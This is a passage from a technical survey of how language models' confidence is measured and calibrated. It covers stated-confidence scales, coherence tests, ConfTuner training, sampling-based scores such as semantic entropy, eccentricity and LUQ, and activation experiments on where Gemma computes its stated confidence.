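Dai and Wang tested whether a different scale would help. They measured how well confidence separated right from wrong answers, relative to what the model's accuracy would allow, with 1 as the ideal. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse, but 0 to 20 did slightly better than 0 to 100 for every model. GPT-5.2 went from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89.

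Scales that started higher gave worse results. With a range of 60 to 100, the models' replies stayed near the top instead of spreading out, and GPT-5.2 fell to 0.69. Models also kept favoring round numbers when the range was unusual. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of each model's replies were well outside the range. A developer who wants a different range is better off asking for a familiar one and rescaling the numbers afterwards.

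Confidence classes can improve calibration but make ranking somewhat worse. Yoon and colleagues replaced their ten classes with a bare probability and retested four reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer. On TriviaQA, ECE rose for all four models, from 0.042 to 0.184 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. AUROC also rose for all four, from 0.782 to 0.806 for the same model. Numbers might therefore be better for a system that only ranks claims, and classes for one that applies a fixed threshold.

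Another option is to average the confidence stated in several replies, which evens out random variation but cannot remove overconfidence that all the replies share. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) averaged stated confidence over three prompts for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This took three times the computation and reduced ECE only slightly. Averaged over five datasets, ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.276 for Llama 3.1, from 0.378 to 0.360 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.439 to 0.417 for Ministral.

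### Reasoning before the number

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found no benefit from reasoning, but Yoon and colleagues found one in models trained to reason at length. They compared six such models, all with about 32 billion parameters, with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. By their count, the reasoning model was better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their tables show identical figures for two of the models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, on all six datasets. This is probably a copying error, so the evidence covers only five reasoning models.

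The trivia results are the most informative because the two kinds of model had similar accuracy there. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right 72% of the time with an ECE of 0.129, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 73% of the time with an ECE of 0.042. Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the better calibration.

To see what made the difference, the researchers edited R1-Distill's reasoning traces and had the model state its confidence again. Removing the part where it assessed its own confidence raised ECE only slightly, to 0.063. Removing the parts where it considered other answers or went back on a step raised ECE to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this exploratory style. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

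This helps explain the earlier negative result. A short explanation that leads straight to an answer mostly gives reasons for that answer, much like R1-Distill's traces without the detours. But making models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration further.

After a reasoning trace, token confidence is close to 1 for whichever answer the trace reached, but the model can still write "60%" if the trace contained serious doubts. It does this less often than it should, and R1-Distill rarely chose a confidence class below 55%.

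### How well calibrated are the 2026 models?

Results for recent frontier models vary widely between tasks, even for the same model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models answering questions as agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the study's "clean" condition and mildly overconfident in the "buried" one, where the evidence was harder to find.

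*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models' average stated confidence with their accuracy at telling real portraits from generated ones. The gap was 0.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29 points for Llama 4 Maverick, which stated 87.5% on average and was right 58.3% of the time. Comparing averages is a weaker test than ECE because overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. The leading models from July were also up to 12.4 points more confident when right than when wrong, while most of the June models showed almost no difference.

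The largest errors come from a much harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave the probability that it could settle each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its stated probabilities averaged 62%, but it solved 10% of the conjectures. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had always answered 50%. Always answering 10% would have scored 0.093, but that requires knowing the success rate in advance.

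The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved three of the eight problems it rated between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 it rated between 50% and 59%. Its typical mistake was to treat a plausible reduction of the problem as a full proof. The same mistake would matter in an argumentative LLM, which has to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

Benchmarks that cover several models also show a wide spread. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen models and one person. The two best models and the person had Brier scores between 0.102 and 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25%.

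Some stated confidence contains no useful information. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a narrow case study in which six frontier models had to identify which text a teenager had written. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high number was better evidence of which model had written it than of whether the answer was right.

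With results this varied, a developer needs to measure stated confidence on claims similar to those the system will judge.

### Do a claim and its negation add up to one?

Calibration tests need to know which claims are true. Coherence tests do not, because they check only whether a model's probabilities fit together. The simplest one asks about a claim $A$ and its negation, which should satisfy

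$$P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1.$$

If a model gives 0.7 to "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain" and 0.6 to "Kepler's works were never banned in Spain", at least one number is wrong. A system with a cut-off of 0.5 would accept both claims.

Freedman and Toni ran this test on claims that GPT-4o wrote and they checked by hand, averaging five replies per claim. Across seven models, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by more than 0.1 in 72% of pairs. This happened in 94% of pairs for Llama 3 8B and 59% for GPT-4o, which they tested on 100 claims instead of 400.

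Another test compared each claim with a narrower version of it. A narrower claim has more ways to be false, so it should get a lower probability. GPT-4o gave the narrower claim a lower probability in only 66% of pairs. Ties counted as failures, and a model that uses only a few round numbers will produce many ties, so round numbers may explain some of the failures.

One of their experiments fits this explanation. They averaged the model's five most likely number tokens, weighted by probability, instead of using the number it wrote. In their example, the model gives 0.803 to "95", 0.179 to "90" and small probabilities to three other numbers, for an average of 94. This score is finer, so ties are less likely. GPT-4o's success rate on narrower claims rose from 66% to 76%, but the share of negation pairs that missed by more than 0.1 barely changed.

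Stated confidence can be more coherent than token confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning switched off, on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. The two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1. The sums were off by 0.122 on average when the model stated its probabilities, and by 0.293 when the probability of "yes" as the first token was used instead. The model rejected both statements in 196 pairs according to its token probabilities, and accepted both or rejected both in 57 according to its stated ones. The paper also cites an earlier comparison in which GPT-5 passed the negation test almost perfectly.

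Frontier models from late 2026 mostly pass these simple checks too. Potash (2026) tested seven models in *Latent Coherence* and found that probabilities that should add up to 1 were typically off by 0.02 or less. His prompts contained all the relevant evidence, while Freedman and Toni tested claims that depended on what the model had learned in training, so the two results are not directly comparable.

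Potash's main test was harder. One item asks whether a factory will close, given reports from several newspapers, one of which might be careful or careless. The correct probability that this newspaper is careful is 0.258. The factory has a 0.114 chance of closing if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be

$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307.$$

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Some other models did much worse on claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words. On these claims, the average gap was equivalent to moving from 50% to about 65% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 50% to about 69% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Arguments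 also often have several linked steps and no numbers.

A large gap is a useful warning that the direct answer may be inaccurate. Depending on the model, direct answers were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times further from the truth when the gap was large than when it was small. A developer could use such checks on arguments, which have no answer key. However, the check does not show which of the two numbers to trust, and a model that always answers 0.5 would pass the negation test even though its answers carry no information. Asking again in different words helps only some models. It would remove most of the inconsistency of GLM 5.3, whose gaps varied around zero, but much of Gemini 3.8 Flash's inconsistency persisted across wordings.

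### Training a model to state better numbers

Prompting uses whatever habits a model already has. Training can change them, but it needs a target, and nobody knows the true probability that a particular answer is correct. The ConfTuner method of Li, Wu and colleagues needs only to know whether each answer was right. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and then writes "Confidence:" followed by a whole number from 0 to 100.
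2. At the position of that number, the method takes the logits $f_0,\dots,f_{100}$ of the number tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. A softmax over these logits alone gives each number $i$ a probability $q_i$.

3. A comparison with the answer key sets $y$ to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The loss is the squared error of each possible number, weighted by the probability that the model would write it:

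$$\ell(q,y)=\sum_{i=0}^{100}q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

5. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss over many questions.

Suppose the model puts a probability of 0.8 on writing "90" and 0.2 on writing "50". The loss is $0.8\times0.81+0.2\times0.25=0.698$ if the answer is wrong and 0.058 if it is right. If the model gets half of such questions right, the average loss is 0.378. Always writing "50" would lower it to 0.25.

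The loss is a version of the Brier score for written numbers, so its average is lowest when the model always writes its true chance of being right as a percentage, rounded to the nearest whole number.

Li, Wu and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually take several steps to answer, and tested them on that dataset and four others. The table gives the average ECE over all five.

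| Model | Before training | After ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 |

The improvement was largest on HotpotQA itself, where Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041. Gains on other datasets varied. Llama's ECE fell a lot on TriviaQA (0.190 to 0.039) but only slightly on StrategyQA (0.147 to 0.139), and Qwen's did not improve on grade-school math. Discrimination also improved, with an AUROC up to 14.4% higher than that of the best alternative method, whereas the squared-error reward of Wang, Luo and colleagues had improved only ECE. The models also ranked their answers better when they had to state their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", although they had trained only on numbers.

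Cacioli tried a different target, aiming for Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply a confidence that would otherwise take ten replies to estimate. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it would learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but the count uses the answer key, so it measures accuracy on each question and not just agreement between samples.

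Cacioli's preregistered experiment failed. It kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid training on wrong answers. Nearly all the remaining confidence targets were therefore high, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, which meant stopping under the registered rules.

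Cacioli then ran an unplanned experiment with all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 from token probabilities. Shuffling the same targets between questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the model had learned more than a reply format. But accuracy still fell to 49.7%, and the model stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%. A developer could correct the calibration by replacing the two numbers with 22% and 77%, but would still have only two levels of confidence. The result also needs replication because it comes from one small model and a change made after seeing the data.

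Both methods also need an answer key, which arguments do not have.

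## Scoring agreement among repeated samples

Sampling-based confidence needs no answer key, so in principle it can score arguments as well as answers. Counting is enough for yes-or-no replies like those in the Kepler example. For sentences or paragraphs, semantic entropy, eccentricity and LUQ all use a natural language inference (NLI) model to determine which replies agree. An NLI model is a small classifier that predicts whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. These methods produce uncertainty scores, so a higher number means less agreement.

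### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a score for how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. The NLI model reads both answers with the question in front of them, because "Paris" on its own doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris".
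3. Estimate the probability $p(c\mid x)$ of each cluster $c$ given the prompt $x$, and compute the entropy:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\ln p(c\mid x)$$

The simplest estimate of a cluster's probability is its share of the samples. If ten samples fall into clusters of six, three and one, the entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90.$$

The score is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Ten samples with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with all different meanings would score $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

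This counting version needs only the text of the replies. The main version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also needs token probabilities. It adds up the likelihoods of the strings in each cluster and divides each sum by the total for all clusters. If three clusters have sums of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, their probabilities become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.80. The two versions performed about equally well.

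The original 2023 estimator averages $-\ln p(c\mid x)$ over the clusters, giving each cluster the same weight however rare it is. For cluster probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives 1.34, whereas weighting the clusters by probability gives 0.90. LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty methods, offers this estimator and one other (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*). Semantic entropies from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

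Dividing by the total also hides how much of the model's probability the samples cover. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* with five answers to a question about whose coronation a William Walton march was for. The answers hold 80% of the model's probability in one scenario and 40% in the other, but semantic entropy is the same in both. Their alternative assigns the missing probability to "any possible answer" and scores the second scenario as more uncertain (2.20 bits against 1.83). They tested it on short answers. The problem should be worse for arguments, because any one long text has a tiny probability and ten samples cover almost none of the distribution.

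The result also depends on the clustering. Kuhn and colleagues checked their NLI model against 300 hand-labelled generations and found it 92.7% accurate on trivia answers and 95.5% on answers about a passage. It can be hard to judge whether a grouping is wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Farquhar and colleagues' clustering separated these answers, which made the model look unsure. Changing the clustering tool may not help much. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a language model, an NLI model and an embedding method with a human's grouping of the same answers, and none was clearly best.

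### Eccentricity

Clustering forces a yes-or-no decision on each pair of answers. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, point out that some pairs fall in between. If the question is which city had Zeus as its patron, "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. Eccentricity, one of several scores they propose, keeps the degrees of similarity:

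1. For each pair of samples $i$ and $j$, the NLI model gives the probability that one entails the other. The average of the two directions is the similarity $w_{ij}$, between 0 and 1.
2. The similarities form a graph, with samples as points and similarities as the weights of the lines between them. If $W$ is the matrix of similarities and $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding each sample's total similarity to all samples, the graph's normalised Laplacian is

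$$L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$$

3. The $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each sample $k$ coordinates, its embedding $v_i$. Samples that entail each other end up close together.
4. The score measures how far the $m$ samples lie from their average position $\bar v$:

$$U_{\mathrm{Ecc}}(x)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert v_i-\bar v\rVert^2}$$

Suppose similarity is exactly 1 within each of the same clusters of six, three and one, and 0 between clusters. With one eigenvector per cluster, each sample in the cluster of six is 0.26 from the centre, each in the cluster of three is 0.48 away, and the single sample is 0.95 away. The total score is $\sqrt 2$, or 1.41.

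In the idealised case where entailment scores are all or nothing, eccentricity equals $\sqrt{k-1}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters, regardless of their sizes. Real entailment scores are rarely this clear-cut, so partial overlaps also affect the result. Even so, eccentricity can rank prompts quite differently from semantic entropy.

Lin and colleagues also use each sample's distance from the centre to score confidence in that particular answer, with shorter distances giving higher confidence. In the example, an answer from the group of six would rank above the outlier, although both came from the same prompt and share the same $U_{\mathrm{Ecc}}$. The individual distances were usually better at predicting whether a given answer was right.

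### LUQ

Both methods compare whole replies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, found that with long replies this made nearly every pair look similar, even when the details differed. Their method, whose name stands for long-text uncertainty quantification, splits each reply into sentences. For each sentence $s$ and each other reply $r'$, an NLI model produces a logit $l_e$ for "$r'$ entails $s$" and a logit $l_c$ for "$r'$ contradicts $s$". The support for the sentence is

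$$P(\text{entail}\mid s,r')=\frac{e^{l_e}}{e^{l_e}+e^{l_c}}$$

For example, logits of 3 and 1 give a score of 0.88. The average score over a reply's sentences is that reply's similarity to $r'$, and its average similarity to all the other replies is the confidence in that reply. The uncertainty of the prompt is 1 minus the average confidence across replies.

LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.luq* implements a simpler version of LUQ that applies the formula once to each pair of full replies. It leaves out sentence splitting, which was meant to make the method work on long texts. Zhou and colleagues used this version to score arguments, so their results do not show how well the original would do. CVS Health's *Long-Text Uncertainty Quantification (LUQ)* describes another library, which keeps the splitting and scores each sentence or claim separately.

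Both versions of the formula leave out the neutral class. This is a problem for unrelated texts, because the score then depends on whether entailment or contradiction is slightly more likely, when both are very unlikely. Suppose the NLI model gives logits of −1 for entailment, −2 for contradiction and 5 for neutral. The probability of entailment among all three classes is 0.002, but LUQ's similarity is 0.73. Swapping the first two logits would lower the similarity to 0.27.

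The table compares the three scores for ten samples, again with similarities of exactly 1 within clusters and 0 between them.

| Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy (counts) | Eccentricity | LUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 1.41 | 0.38 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 1.41 | 0.60 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 1.09 | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

### Why agreement can indicate correctness

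A model tends to give the same answer in every sample if it has learned that answer, but otherwise it often makes up answers that vary from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues call these arbitrary errors confabulations. For instance, when given the same prompt asking for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one.

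In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments with ten samples per question, a 30-billion-parameter model's answers formed an average of 1.9 clusters on the trivia questions it got right and 3.9 on those it got wrong. Farquhar and colleagues then tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks with sentence-length answers. Its average AUROC was 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning.

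Agreement cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. If training data contain a popular misconception, all ten samples may repeat it, giving an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues name this as a limit of their method, as do Lin and colleagues. Consistent with this, Tian and colleagues found that agreement among ChatGPT's samples was much worse calibrated on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA than on ordinary trivia.

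Arguments make this worse, because the prompt tells the model which side to take. The model may repeat one famous bad argument for a false claim in every sample, but give a different good argument for a true claim each time. Agreement would then favor the bad argument, because it measures how predictable an argument is, which is only loosely related to how strong it is.

### Long answers

Long texts can differ in content without conflicting. One biography might describe a person's family and another their career, and both could be accurate. Neither entails the other, so a score based on entailment indicates low confidence. A score based on the absence of contradiction can instead indicate too much confidence. Lin and colleagues show ten answers to a question about why the plague of Athens was so devastating, including "There's no cure" and "a large flock of birds". Few of them contradict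 each other, so the contradiction-based score indicated high confidence, although most of the answers were poor.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of length on two models with 7 and 12 billion parameters. It used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 when the scores rank outputs perfectly by quality and 0 when the ranking is no better than random.

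| Output length in characters | Semantic entropy | Eccentricity, entailment | Eccentricity, contradiction | Sequence likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–24 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 86–138 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 139–210 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The group with the longest outputs, up to about 170 words, is the closest to a written argument. Semantic entropy performs much worse on this group than on shorter outputs, but still better than sequence likelihood, and entailment-based eccentricity still performs fairly well. The groups also differ in task, since short outputs are mostly answers to questions and longer ones include translations, summaries and worked math problems.

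Eccentricity did much worse on the biographies that Zhang and colleagues collected from six models. A good uncertainty score should have a strong negative correlation with the share of correct facts. The correlation ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 for eccentricity and from −0.85 to −0.60 for LUQ. For semantic entropy, which they could compute for only three of the models, it ranged from −0.59 to −0.51. The biographies averaged more than 200 words and each contained dozens of facts, so a single comparison of two whole texts could easily miss the facts that differed. A version of LUQ that first split the text into individual facts did better than the original for every model.

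LUQ's correlation was weakest for GPT-4, the most accurate of the six models. GPT-4 declined to write about many of the more obscure people, which removed some of the cases where confabulation was most likely. This suggests agreement is less informative about models that already avoid questions they can't answer.

Farquhar and colleagues also split biographies into individual claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each question three times. The claim's score is the semantic entropy of the set containing these answers and the claim itself. The same approach could check the factual statements in an argument one by one, but it would not show whether they support the conclusion.

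### Questions with several defensible answers

Samples can disagree even when the model knows the answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are reasonable answers, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. If half the samples give 2017 and half give 2018, semantic entropy is 0.69, the same as when a model guesses evenly between a right and a wrong answer.

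Many studies avoid this problem by choosing questions with one clear answer. Zhang and colleagues excluded ambiguous and unanswerable questions, so LUQ's good results on biographies are little evidence of how it would perform on contested questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that sampling did worse than stated confidence in their experiments partly because the arguments were long and contentious, but they did not test these two factors separately.

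The method of Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues handles a milder form of ambiguity, in which one answer is more precise than another. For example, "Queen Elizabeth II" entails "Queen Elizabeth", but not vice versa. Standard semantic entropy puts the two answers in separate clusters, as if they conflicted, while the newer method treats one as a more precise version of the other. The newer method would not help with the Super Bowl question, where the two answers are equally precise.

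Contested claims are an important case for an argumentative LLM because they most need arguments on both sides. If the model can defend a position in several good ways, its samples will differ, and sampling will give each argument a low score.

### Turning raw scores into base confidences

A base score must be between 0 and 1, with higher values for stronger arguments. Semantic entropy ranges from 0 to the logarithm of the number of samples, and eccentricity can also exceed 1. LUQ stays between 0 and 1, but subtracting it from 1 gives the average similarity between samples, not the probability of being right. In the example where the samples split six, three and one, the average similarity would be 0.40, although 60% of the samples gave the most common answer.

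Vashurin and colleagues describe four ways to convert raw scores, all of which use a separate set of examples:

- Linear scaling maps the range of raw scores onto 0 to 1.
- Quantile scaling replaces each score with its rank among the examples.
- Binned calibration groups examples with similar scores and uses the average quality of each group as the confidence. This can change the order of the scores.
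- Isotonic calibration fits a curve from score to quality that never changes direction, which preserves the order.

Only the last two methods make the number reflect how good the outputs are, and they need a quality label for each example. Most arguments have no such labels, so only linear or quantile scaling can be used. Quantile scaling, which Zhou and colleagues use in a binned form, scores each argument relative to the others in the collection, so those with the least agreement get a confidence near 0 even if all the arguments are excellent.

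The raw scores also change with the sampling temperature. In Kuhn and colleagues' trivia experiments, semantic entropy had its highest AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1. Zhou and colleagues generated their arguments at 0.7 but drew the samples for scoring at 1, so the scores describe a more varied set of arguments than the set each original argument came from.

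### Scoring a prompt or scoring a claim

All three uncertainty scores describe the set of replies to a prompt. If a system samples ten supporting arguments and keeps one, the score is the same whichever one it keeps. Using this score as the kept argument's base confidence assumes the argument is typical. Eccentricity and LUQ have confidence scores for individual replies that avoid this assumption, but only for replies in the sample.

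A claim from outside the model has no such sample. One solution is to turn the claim into a question, as in the Kepler example, and sample answers to that. The share of answers that agree with the claim can then serve as the confidence score. Entropy can't, because it is 0 whether all ten replies are "yes" or all ten are "no".

Adding the claim to the set of answers, as Farquhar and colleagues do, only partly solves this. If all three new answers agree with each other and contradict the claim, the clusters have sizes of three and one, and the entropy is 0.56. If one of the three agrees with the claim instead, the clusters have two answers each, and the entropy rises to 0.69. The claim therefore gets a lower uncertainty score when every new answer contradicts it than when one agrees with it. Averaging how strongly the new answers entail the claim, as CVS Health does for the parts of a long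 reply, would rank the two cases correctly.

### What sampling costs

Most of the computation goes into generating the samples. Farquhar and colleagues use ten per question for sentence-length answers, which is also LM-Polygraph's default. Lin and colleagues mostly use twenty, but found that even three made it much easier to filter out wrong trivia answers.

Ten samples form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 NLI calls. Eccentricity and the simplified LUQ need all 90. Semantic entropy can compare each new sample with just one member of each existing cluster. For clusters of six, three and one, that means comparing 12 to 22 pairs, depending on the order of the samples. The original LUQ checks every sentence against every other reply, so ten replies of five sentences each take 450 calls.

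NLI calls usually take little compute. Kuhn and colleagues report that comparing a pair of answers took much less time than generating a single token with their main model. Comparisons take more compute when a large language model makes them, as in Farquhar and colleagues' main experiments, where GPT-3.5 judged entailment. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the NLI calls with distances between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each answer, but it still needs the sampled answers.

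In an argumentative LLM, the number of model calls grows with the number of arguments. If the system writes one supporting and one attacking argument for a claim, and then one of each for both of those arguments, it has six arguments to score. Taking ten samples for each requires 60 additional generations and, for eccentricity, 540 NLI calls. Asking the model to state its confidence in each argument takes six short replies.

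## What the model computes when it states a number

A stated confidence could restate the model's token probabilities in words. Asking for a number would then add no information, and any gap between the two scores would come from poor wording. Alternatively, the model could judge its answer separately, using information that the token probabilities lack. Researchers can test which is true in open-weight models by reading and changing the activations, the internal numbers the model computes at each token.

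### Two hypotheses about timing, two about content

A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the activation at every token. A mechanism called attention lets each update use the activations of earlier tokens but not later ones, so what the model computes at one point in a prompt cannot depend on the text that follows.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues use this one-way flow to distinguish between two hypotheses about when the model evaluates its answer. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model evaluates its answer only when prompted for a rating. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it evaluates the answer as soon as it finishes writing it, stores the result and retrieves it when prompted.

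They also compare two hypotheses about what stated confidence reflects: fluency, meaning how probable the answer's tokens were, or an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The model could give a low rating to a wrong answer it wrote fluently only if the second hypothesis is true.

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own earlier answer, a newline, instructions for choosing one of ten confidence classes, and finally "Confidence:". The model produces its rating at the last colon. The newline comes before the instructions, so any confidence signal there must have formed without the model being asked for a rating. One weakness is that the prompt opens by introducing an answer the model gave earlier, which may already lead the model to evaluate that answer to some extent.

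The instructions did not allow written reasoning, so the model had to produce its rating directly from its activations. Under these conditions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

### Five interventions on Gemma 3 27B

Activation steering adds a chosen direction to an activation to test whether the output changes. Kumaran and colleagues used the difference between the average activations of 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction should not just encode correctness. Across 200 trials per layer and position, adding the direction at the newline raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. The effect at the final colon peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at two control positions, the token just after the newline and an earlier colon in the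 instructions.

Activation patching damages the input and then restores a single activation to see how much of the original output returns. In 200 high-confidence trials, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, and the rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the newline's activation at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the token after it. Restoring the final colon's activation in later layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the model computes its output from that position. The newline's partial recovery means it holds some of the relevant information. The rest may reach the output by other routes, or the damage elsewhere in the prompt may mask it.

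Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over many trials, which removes information specific to the current trial. Over 400 trials, this partly disrupted the ratings when applied at the newline (mostly around layer 25) and at the colon (after layer 30), but not at the token after the newline.

An activation swap inserts the activation from a different question. The experiment used 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence trials as recipients, with some low-confidence trials repeated because only 221 were available. Inserting a newline activation from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the opposite swap raised the rating, with a peak at layer 26. Control swaps between trials with similar confidence produced no such directional shift. This is the best evidence that the newline activation encodes confidence and not just the content of the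 answer.

Attention blocking stops one token position from attending to another. The researchers ran 500 trials with a shortened prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking attention in 12 layers at a time. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking a control token did. Blocking the colon's attention to the newline changed up to 21%, at layers 30 to 36, and blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. Information therefore seems to flow from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

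The full prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the colon. There, blocking only the direct link between the two had no effect, probably because the information also passed through the tokens in between. Wider blocks did change the ratings:

| What later tokens could not read | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| The newline | 20% |
| The last answer token | 50% |
| The last answer token, with only the newline still able to read it | 20% |
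| All answer tokens | 70% |
| All answer tokens, with only the newline still able to read them | 40% |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that cached retrieval is the main route, though not the only one. The table supports the view that the newline is important, but 80% of ratings stayed the same when no other token could attend to it. When only the newline could attend to the answer, 40% of ratings still changed, so other tokens must normally attend to the answer too. Some of these tokens are in the instructions, so the model may do part of the evaluation after the request has begun.

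### How much the token probabilities explain

To test the content hypotheses, Kumaran and colleagues predicted stated confidence from the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the answer's token log-probabilities, and from the log-probabilities of its first and last tokens. Together these six measures explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the newline's activation at layer 40 explained a further 38%. That figure may be an underestimate, because a linear probe with a different setting explained about 75% at the same position in another analysis of theirs.

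For comparison, the model's ratings of the same questions in an earlier prompt explained 40% of the variance. Stated confidence is therefore fairly stable, and token probabilities leave most of the stable part unexplained.

They also tried steering, patching and ablation at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the first answer token. None of these changed the stated confidence. If the model read its rating from the signals that produced the answer, these interventions should have changed the rating.

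Stated confidence in Gemma therefore looks like a separate judgement from the likelihood of the answer's own tokens, but it was slightly less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75 for the average token log-probability. The experiments did not test whether P(True), another token score, draws on the same stored evaluation as stated confidence. It could, because the model computes P(True) after reading the whole answer.

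### What replicated in other models

Steering, patching, ablation and swaps gave the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering had a weaker effect. The main findings also held for Gemma with a scale from 0 to 100, and with math and multiple-choice questions.

The third model, Magistral Small, has 24 billion parameters and writes a reasoning trace before it answers. Patching and swaps again pointed to the newline after the answer, but ablating the newline had no more effect than ablating the control token. Linear probes found information about confidence spread along the trace, mostly near the end, so this information could probably reach the final colon directly from the trace. The newline may hold just one of many copies of it in a reasoning model.

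Even Magistral had to give its rating without further reasoning, so the experiments do not cover models that write about their doubts before choosing a number. Yoon and colleagues found the best calibration in that setting.

### Accuracy and stated confidence lie along different directions

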